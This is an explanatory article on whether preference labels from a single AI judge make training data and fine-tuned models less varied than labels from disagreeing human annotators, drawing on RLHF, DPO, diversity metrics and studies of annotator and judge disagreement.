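# Does a single AI judge make training data less varied than disagreeing human annotators do?

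## How do preference labels decide what a model learns to write?

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a text and drawing from them. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of example answers. The next stage uses preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt someone judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example for a model to copy.

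The person who chooses the better answer is an annotator. Since late 2022 developers have also used model judges, which are language models prompted to compare or score answers. Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better, while one model judge with one set of instructions applies much the same criteria every time. That consistency could reduce variety in the answers that the labels select as training data, in the answers that the model writes after training, in both, or in neither. Most of the best-known comparisons between people and model judges measure whether the judges pick good answers. That is a separate question, because a model's answers can improve while growing more alike, or get worse without losing any variety.

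### One prompt, one choice

Given the prompt "Write a short poem about the sea", the policy (the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers) can produce a different poem each time it is sampled. Poem A might be a rhymed quatrain about waves, and poem B an unrhymed piece about a harbour at low tide. If an annotator reads both and picks A, the label consists of the prompt, A as the winner and B as the loser.

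A preference label carries very little information. In its basic form it records no reason and no margin, so it looks the same whether the annotator loved the chosen candidate or could barely tell the two apart. It also covers only the candidates the annotator was shown. These usually come from the model as it was before preference training, so a kind of poem that never appears among the samples can never win a comparison. Developers compensate by collecting many labels, typically tens of thousands in RLHF, the version of this process with human annotators.

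### Fine-tuning on chosen answers

The simplest use of the label is to keep A, discard B and continue ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing training methods cheaply, includes this as a baseline.

A more demanding method, best-of-n selection, draws many answers instead of two. The policy writes n poems, a scorer rates them, and only the highest-scoring poem is kept. AlpacaFarm's default is n = 1024, so the method would discard 1,023 sea poems for every one it keeps, based on the scores alone. Selection by itself only filters what users see and doesn't change the model. It becomes a training method when developers fine-tune the model on the selected answers, which is called expert iteration or rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

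### A reward model and a KL penalty

Best-of-n selection needs a score for poems that no annotator has ever read. The usual source is a reward model, a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that gives a single number. They train it on the preference labels, and the link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons:

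$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B)}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two poems, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that A wins the comparison. Equal scores give each poem a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every poem's score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

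The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who reads it. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share the same preference mechanism. But the people who label real datasets differ in values, expertise and attention. If half of them like rhyme and half hate it, the reward model still has only one score per answer to represent that split.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes a poem, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts probability towards poems that score well. If reward were all that counted, the ideal policy would write the single top-scoring sea poem every time. So developers subtract a penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

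$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbols are:

- $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi$ writes to it.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and answers.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage.
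- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely write.
- $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, the price of moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains the diversity of what the policy writes by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well it does the second job depends on β, as the exact solution of the objective makes clear:

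$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the reference model writes only poems A and B, each half the time, and that A scores one point higher. With β = 1 the trained policy writes A 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 it writes A 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 poem B all but disappears, at about one draw in 22,000. The labels and the reward model are identical in all three cases. (Actual training only approximates this solution, so real numbers will be messier.)

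### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the solution above and rearrange it to express the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from each label:

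$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference into a probability. Lowering the loss raises the probability of poem A relative to poem B, and the effect is stronger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. The policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training, which saves much computation. DPO still has a β, and it still assumes that one score per answer can explain everyone's choices.

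### People or a model as the judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels, and the reward model then replaces them during training. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses labels from a model judge instead, and the rest of the process can stay the same.

RLAIF starts with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. Human annotators chose the more helpful answer in 135,296 comparisons, and a model judge chose the less harmful one in 182,831. For each of its comparisons, the judge received a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle for choosing between them, laid out as a multiple-choice question. The developers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, so even the earliest RLAIF judge did not work from one fixed instruction.

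Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for the two options as the label, instead of recording only its choice. A label of 0.7 to 0.3 represents one judge's uncertainty about one pair, which may not match how 100 human annotators would split. When they had the judge reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 1. They eventually restricted the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, because the trained model otherwise gave more extreme answers.

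Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained reward models on AI labels alone to compare them with reward models trained on human labels. Their judge tended to favour a reply because of its position, so they asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. They also tried a version with no preference labels, in which the judge rates each new answer on its own, from 1 to 10, during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each.

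Developers switched to AI labels mainly to save money and time. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and Dubois and colleagues estimate that their simulated annotators cost a fiftieth as much. Both estimates use prices from a few years ago. Speed matters most when the goal changes, because a developer who wants a different kind of answer can rewrite the principles and run the judge again, whereas RLHF would need a new round of human labelling. Bai and colleagues had other motives too, including wanting to state the aims of training in a short list that anyone could read.

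People still write the judge's instructions, and according to Liu and colleagues, many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a human or AI judge because a program can check whether the answer is right, but no such check exists for a poem.

### Measuring output variety

Output variety is how much a model's answers differ from one another in wording, meaning or viewpoint. Researchers usually measure it by sampling a batch of answers, say ten poems about the sea, and comparing them. The result can depend on whether the answers all come from one prompt or each come from a different prompt, because a model can vary its answers across prompts while repeating itself when given the same prompt again.

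The standard measure of variety in wording is the share of distinct n-grams, which is the number of different n-word runs in the batch divided by the total number of runs. Two poems that open "the sea is grey" and "the sea is calm" contain six two-word runs between them, of which four are different, for a score of 0.67. The measure goes back to *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), which aimed to stop conversation models from giving "safe, commonplace responses" such as "I don't know". It is easy to compute, but ten paraphrases of one thought score well on it. Longer texts tend to score worse because common phrases recur, and preference training often lengthens answers. In the summarisation experiments of Lee and colleagues, average length rose from 132 characters to more than 160, whether the labels came from humans or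 an AI.

To measure variety in meaning, researchers use sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which gives its position in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Researchers then measure variety as the average distance between all pairs of texts. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested this and 20 other embedding measures on collections of 10,000 items. They varied how many categories each collection held, how evenly the items filled them and how far apart the categories lay, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. They advise against using average pairwise distance, the most popular of the 21 measures. Several alternatives beat it, and its correlation with the correct ranking was about half as high on real sentences from Wikipedia as on simulated data.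 The choice of embedding model also changed the results, and a model built to detect style could not pick up differences in meaning. A small change in average distance is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers have become less or more varied.

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, gives a number that is easier to interpret, the effective number of different answers in a batch. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair among $N$ answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Dividing the table by $N$ and taking its eigenvalues gives $N$ numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$, none of them negative, which add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

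$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Ten identical poems have a Vendi score of 1, and ten poems with nothing in common have a score of 10. Five copies of one poem and five of a quite different one score 2, but nine copies of one and one of the other score about 1.4. Average distance is less helpful as variety grows. When a large batch goes from two equally common kinds of poem to four and then to eight, average distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. Su and colleagues rank the Vendi score second among measures for general use, behind graph entropy.

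Viewpoint is harder to capture with any of these measures. An essay for a new tax and an essay against it share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so an embedding model may well place them close together. Studies of opinion therefore tend to need their own categories, such as which side an answer takes. A high score also doesn't mean the answers are good, since ten strings of random words would score as very varied. Friedman and Dieng say that their score should be used alongside a separate measure of quality.

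## How much more do human annotators disagree than a model judge?

When several people label the same pairs of answers to chat prompts, they disagree on a quarter to two-fifths of the pairs, even after researchers exclude the pairs nobody felt strongly about. A model judge usually gives one verdict per pair, so the data it labels contain no disagreement. Whether that difference makes the data less varied depends on why people disagree and on what stays constant about the judge.

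"Consistent" can mean three things here. It can mean that a judge repeats its own verdicts, choosing the same poem whenever it receives the same two in the same order. It can mean that a judge applies one preference to every pair, such as favouring rhymed poems over unrhymed ones. Or it can mean that judges from different companies share a preference, so that they all favour the same poems. One kind of consistency doesn't guarantee another. For example, a judge that always picks the second poem will repeat its verdicts perfectly without having any preference about poetry. And if twenty judges each had a firm but different preference, a developer could recover much of the variety by using all twenty.

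Human disagreement also combines label noise with differences in taste. If Anna picks the rhymed poem today and the unrhymed one tomorrow, her labels are noisy. If she always picks the rhymed poem and Ben always picks the other, they have different tastes. When a single round of labelling gives each poem one vote, we can't tell whether noise or taste caused the split. The cause matters because a judge that overrides Ben's taste removes something that some readers want, while one that doesn't copy Anna's inconsistency may just be more accurate.

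### Why people split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the reasons. It uses the individual votes from two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and either called a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored both answers in each pair on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

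A pair counted as split if annotators disagreed about the better answer and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it used human labels without the sharpest splits.

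Zhang and colleagues then read 100 split pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
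| Style | Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

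The examples show why people would differ. One model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the other wrote 53. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Another prompt asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the choice between the two nonsense poems depends on which one the reader enjoys more.

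Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, and that most come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is good evidence that people had something real to disagree about, but weaker evidence that their tastes are stable, because the researchers assigned the causes by reading the pairs. An annotator might prefer the longer answer on Monday and the shorter one on Friday, and the disagreement would still be attributed to length. Three of the researchers also sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset to check the categories, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

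Asking the same people twice is a better test of taste. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) came close to this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, half chosen to test helpfulness and half harmlessness. Two students labelled each pair twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better answer or "neither".

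When choosing, two students agreed 59% of the time, and a student's choice matched their own ratings only 60% of the time. Kappa was 0.40 between two students and 0.50 between one student's two attempts, a slightly clearer difference. This suggests that firm tastes did not drive most of the disagreement, because people should then have agreed with themselves far more than with someone else.

The students also tended to disagree on different items in each format. How far two students differed on an item in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with how far they differed in the other, and the sets of items with strong disagreement overlapped by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure related but different things, so the change of format must account for some of the instability. They had also kept the instructions vague to encourage personal interpretations.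 Repeating one format with the same people would show how much of the disagreement was noise. Until someone does that on a dataset like MultiPref, it seems safest to assume that human disagreement reflects a good deal of both taste and noise, in unknown proportions.

### How reward models and judges score split pairs

A reward model could at least reflect a split between annotators, whatever its cause, by giving the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this. They trained the usual Bradley–Terry models and also regression models that predict the 1-to-5 scores directly. They trained each kind both on combined labels and on every individual vote.

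On pairs where annotators agreed, the regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put one answer ahead of the other by an average of 1.57 points. The average lead was 1.22 points on pairs where annotators split, and 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions. Even on pairs that most annotators had scored as equal, it was 0.86.

Training on individual votes shrank the leads on pairs of every kind, not just those where a divided vote pulls the scores both ways. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small lead could serve as a sign of strong disagreement by comparing strongly split pairs with agreed ones. The Bradley–Terry models gave the split pair the smaller lead 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A reward model trained to predict a spread of opinion along with an average score identified the split pair 58% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 62% on MultiPref,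 so the text of the answers does contain some information about disagreement. This model was also as accurate as the ordinary ones at picking the answer people preferred.

A model judge behaved much like the ordinary reward models. Zhang and colleagues gave it a standard prompt that allows ties and recorded how often it named a winner. On MultiPref, it did so about as often when annotators preferred opposite answers as when they agreed, naming a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of split pairs and 76.0% of strongly split ones. It was more likely to call a tie when most annotators had done so, and named a winner for only 42.6% of those pairs. On HelpSteer2, disagreement made somewhat more difference, and the judge named a winner for 64.6% of agreed pairs and 57.3% of split ones.

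The judge also favoured certain kinds of answers on split pairs. When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, refusals that recommended professional help beat those that didn't 77% of the time and lost 12%, while plain statements of inability won 22% and lost 71%. For vague prompts, the judge gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify. A developer who trained on these verdicts would get a model that rarely asks clarifying questions, even though many people would have preferred them.

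Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected many more votes per item. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people voted on each of 500 pairs of answers drawn from the full set. The votes were often widely spread. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four model judges, and with a measure of how predictable each answer was to 56 language models. All of these tracked the human average less closely both on answers of similar quality and on answers that divided the raters.

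Part of that drop occurs because the averages lie close together. Answers of similar quality have similar averages, and divisive answers tend to have averages near the middle of the scale. The same amount of error in a judge's scores lowers the correlation more when the averages vary less. The average also describes a divisive answer poorly. If 12 people give an answer 5 and 13 people give it 1, the average is 2.9, about the same as for an answer that everyone finds mediocre. A judge could therefore match the averages perfectly without capturing any of the disagreement.

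### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

The starkest contrast between people and a judge appears in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which used 60 pairs of short stories written by language models from 20 premises. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and one from a model without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven undergraduates studying English or psychology said which story they preferred overall and which was better on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity. They had to pick one story each time, without knowing which model had written it.

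The readers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's α, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, averaged 0.070 over the six questions. On overall preference, two readers chose the same story 51.9% of the time. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of pairs, and another did in 80%. Together, the readers gave reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. The model judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%.

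The researchers argue that the readers' disagreement reflects taste, because readers spent a reasonable time on each pair, weighted the five qualities differently, and agreed unanimously on three pairs. The unanimous pairs don't prove much, since seven people tossing coins would agree on about one pair in 60. The differences between readers are more convincing. A reader with an underlying rate of 55% would usually land between 43% and 68% over 60 pairs, and at least two of the seven fall well outside that range. The order of the stories was random, so carelessness can't explain a rate of 80%. The reader with that rate must have liked something about the reasoning models' stories that the reader at 36.7% disliked.

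The judge's 98.3% is harder to interpret because the sample is small, with one story per model for each premise and seven readers from a single university. The readers gave DeepSeek-R1 42.9% of their votes, but the 95% interval runs from 27.4% to 57.5%, so a larger group might well have given it a majority.

The construction of the judge matters more than the sample size. The researchers tested several models and prompts on 97 older stories and, for each of the five qualities, kept the set-up that best matched the average human rating. A judge built to predict averages has no way of reproducing the spread between individual readers. It then scored each new story separately from 1 to 5 on every quality, and the story with the higher mean score won the pair, however small the margin. For the DeepSeek pairs the reasoning model's average lead was just 0.21 points, and that was enough for a win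 in 95% of them. A rule that declared a tie for any gap below a quarter of a point would have made the judge look much less decisive. (The readers weren't allowed ties either, so some of their near-even votes may be indifference.)

All 60 pairs also involve the same contrast. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, so someone who just preferred short sentences would have consistently picked GPT-5. Stories with shorter sentences did tend to get higher scores from the judge. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, though, because the two models' sentences hardly differed in length. A judge that favours one model's style 98% of the time might still be unpredictable when choosing between two stories by the same model, but the experiment didn't include any such pairs.

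The 55% is a share of votes, while the 98% is a share of pairs. If all 60 pairs had gone 4–3 to the reasoning model, it would have received 57% of the votes and won 100% of the pairs. A judge that sided with the majority every time could therefore produce a gap this large. That doesn't fully explain the results here, because for DeepSeek the judge went against the readers' overall leaning, but we can conclude little from the size of the gap alone.

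### High agreement can hide a lost minority

A simple calculation explains why. Suppose that for every pair of answers, each person has a 60% chance of choosing A and a 40% chance of choosing B, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both choose A or both choose B:

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

A judge that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, which is more often than two people agree with each other. Its labels are perfectly consistent, but they leave out the 40% of votes that went to B.

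If the majority's share is $p$, two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and the judge agrees with a person with probability $p$. The judge's advantage is

$$p - \big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = (1-p)(2p-1),$$

which is positive for every split between 50/50 and unanimity. It peaks at 75/25, where two people agree 62.5% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 75% of the time. So a judge that beats the human rate of agreement may be doing nothing more than voting with the majority. High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge preserves the variety in their preferences.

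The average rate of agreement doesn't separate taste from noise either. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, everyone chooses the rhymed poem at random 60% of the time, and in another group, 60 people always choose it and 40 never do. Two people picked at random agree 52% of the time in both groups. The difference appears only when researchers compare the same people over many pairs of poems. Any two people in the first group agree on about half the pairs, while any two in the second agree on all of them or none. This comparison requires the same annotators to label many of the same pairs, as the seven story readers did. Large preference datasets often divide the work among many annotators, each of whom sees a small part.

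In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) ran GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers, after removing prompts that have an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with the human labels 70.0%, 68.0% and 70.5% of the time. If people would split 70/30 on every pair, 70% is the best that any judge giving one verdict per pair could do, and two people would agree only 58% of the time. But the disagreement could just as well come from bad choices by the judges. Distinguishing human disagreement from judge error would take several human votes on each pair.

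### Judges that contradict themselves

Whether a model judge repeats its verdicts depends partly on its settings. A developer can remove the randomness from a model's word choices by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Dsouza and Kovatchev did this for their prompted judges so that the same input would always give the same output. Changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict is a more revealing test of consistency than repeating the same input.

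The order of the answers is the obvious candidate. Wedgwood and colleagues shuffled the two answers in each pair, and people chose the second one almost exactly half the time. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 52.1% and Claude 61.2%. These figures imply a minimum rate of contradictions. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, that answer comes second in one order and first in the other, so such pairs contribute exactly 50%. For Claude to reach 61.2%, it must pick the second answer in both orders on at least 22% of pairs. The same arithmetic gives at least 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini. The true rates could be higher, since a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others would show little overall bias.

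Changing the instructions seems to matter less. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), four open models judged answers to scientific questions. At least 84% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step before deciding, and at least 97% did when it included a warning about being swayed by length.

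So even a single judge can be rather inconsistent on some pairs, but this restores little of the variety that people's different tastes add. If a judge picks unrhymed poems only when they come second, its choices on those pairs are label noise in a shuffled dataset. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did in their RLAIF experiments, removes most of this noise and leaves the judge's underlying preferences.

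### Do different judges share a taste?

Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared models with each other. For most of this work, they didn't ask the models to choose between answers but calculated each answer's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and counted the answer with the lower perplexity as the preferred one. Labels from two models usually agreed with a kappa above 0.8, about twice the figure for two students. But three of the comparisons were between a base model and its own fine-tuned version, which would be expected to agree. The comparison closest to one between independent judges used the fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and its kappa was 0.75. All the models were small, and an answer can have low perplexity even if the model would not judge it to be good.

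Models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which makes it harder to get independent opinions from several of the best models.

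Kim and colleagues tested a task that depends more on taste than factual questions do, by having 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that the differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. That figure overstates what the models have in common, because any quirk in the human rating appears in both models' differences and makes them correlate, even if the models' own ratings are unrelated.

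*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that models from different companies write strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues measured average pairwise embedding similarity and found values between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt will always resemble each other to some extent. Even when such answers expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used. The original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but nobody had measured how similar human answers to the same prompts would be. This dispute doesn't affect the findings about ratings, because two models could write nearly identical poems about the sea and still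 rank other people's poems differently.

Direct comparisons of verdicts suggest that model judges share many preferences. In the data of Wedgwood and colleagues, each judge agreed with the other two about 82% of the time and with people about 70% of the time. By the formula above, a 90/10 split on every pair would produce 82% agreement. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and openness to uncertainty. On academic and legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, much worse than chance. On the academic questions, it tended to choose longer, more formal answers where the users preferred short, informal ones.

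*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found less uniformity among a wider range of judges. It tested 21 models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. On average, two judges agreed on 74.0% of overall choices, about what an 85/15 split on every pair would produce. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that gave a definite verdict were in the minority. Some of this extra disagreement may arise because the smallest models are worse at the task, but Cao and colleagues have evidence that much of it reflects differences in taste.

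They separated the differences a judge finds between two answers from the weight it gives each difference. For every pair, they asked each judge to compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and empathy, one at a time and in both orders. They then worked out how much weight each attribute carried in that judge's overall choices. The judges mostly found the same differences. Even when two of them chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That figure excludes two judges with severe position bias, and including them lowers it to 83.6%.

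In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave the same verdict on insight in both orders rated the first more insightful. The judges differed over which quality counted for more. Each judge's priorities were stable, with estimates from separate halves of the data correlating at 0.91 to 0.99, while the average correlation between judges was 0.61. For instance, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while its successor, Gemma 4 31B, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Judges therefore largely agree on the qualities of each answer but consistently weight them differently, so a developer who picks one judge also picks its priorities.

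Cao and colleagues also ran a small comparison with seven people, who agreed on 62.1% of overall choices and 92.3% of attribute comparisons. The model judges also agreed more on attributes than on overall choices. Their overall agreement was higher than the people's, at 74.0%, but the researchers hand-picked the 23 cases that people judged, and the models disagreed on 21 of them. These figures therefore can't show whether people disagree more than models do on ordinary pairs.

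The model judges also differed from one another in the citation experiment. Hou and colleagues used 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had voted on answers to scientific questions, and estimated how particular features affected an answer's chance of winning. A one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of an answer's sources raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points with human voters and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four model judges. More citations lowered it by 3.5 points with human voters and by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained specifically for judging, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, but Skywork barely favoured them.

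Individual researchers may care about citations even though the human effects are small, because the votes pool many people's preferences. If half of them liked answers with many references and the other half disliked them, the pooled effect would be close to zero. With a single judge, there are no opposing votes to offset its preference, so the labels reflect that preference at full strength.

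## How could a consistent judge narrow what is selected?

A single judge's unopposed preferences can narrow a model in two ways. Fewer kinds of answer may get into the training data, or the reward model may learn larger score gaps between the answers the judge likes and the rest. Disagreement between people can limit both effects, but some training methods discard that disagreement before it can do so. The poem examples below are invented, with numbers chosen for convenience.

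### Selecting poems in four styles

Suppose a developer is collecting poems to fine-tune a model on. For every prompt there are four candidates, one in each of four styles, A to D. Someone picks a favourite, and the developer keeps that poem and discards the other three. The mix of styles in the finished collection depends on who does the picking:

| Who picks | A | B | C | D | Entropy | Effective styles |
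|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge that always prefers A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 1 |
| Ten annotators, one drawn at random for each prompt | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.85 bits | 3.6 |
| The same ten annotators, voting on every prompt | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 1 |
| The single judge, with half its choices replaced by random ones | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.55 bits | 2.9 |

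Entropy measures how evenly the collection spreads over the styles. If $p_i$ is the share of style $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when every poem has the same style and highest when all styles are equally common, which gives 2 bits for four styles. The effective number of styles is $2^H$. This equals the Vendi score of a collection in which poems of the same style are identical and poems of different styles have nothing in common.

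Of the ten annotators, four like A best, three like B, two like C and one likes D. If each prompt goes to one of them at random, all four styles get into the collection in those proportions. If all ten vote on every prompt, A wins each time with four votes, and the collection is exactly as narrow as the single judge's. So disagreement among human annotators makes the collection more varied only if the developer keeps their individual choices.

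Random choices also add variety, but they ignore what people prefer. Half of the noisy judge's picks are random, and these give every style an equal 12.5% of the collection, so D gets in as often as B. If hardly anyone wants D, the collection still contains a good deal of it. The annotators pick B three times as often as D because three times as many of them like it best. AlpacaFarm adds noise similar to the judge's by flipping 25% of its simulated labels at random. Picking every poem at random would produce the full 2 bits without any judgement, so higher entropy doesn't by itself mean better data.

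A standard identity from information theory separates the two sources of variety. Let $S$ be the style of the chosen poem and $Z$ the identity of the person who chose it. Then

$$H(S) = H(S \mid Z) + I(S;Z).$$

$H(S \mid Z)$ is the entropy of each person's own choices, averaged over people. The mutual information, $I(S;Z)$, measures how much knowing the chooser reveals about the choice. It can't be negative, so several people's pooled choices are always at least as varied as each person's own choices are on average.

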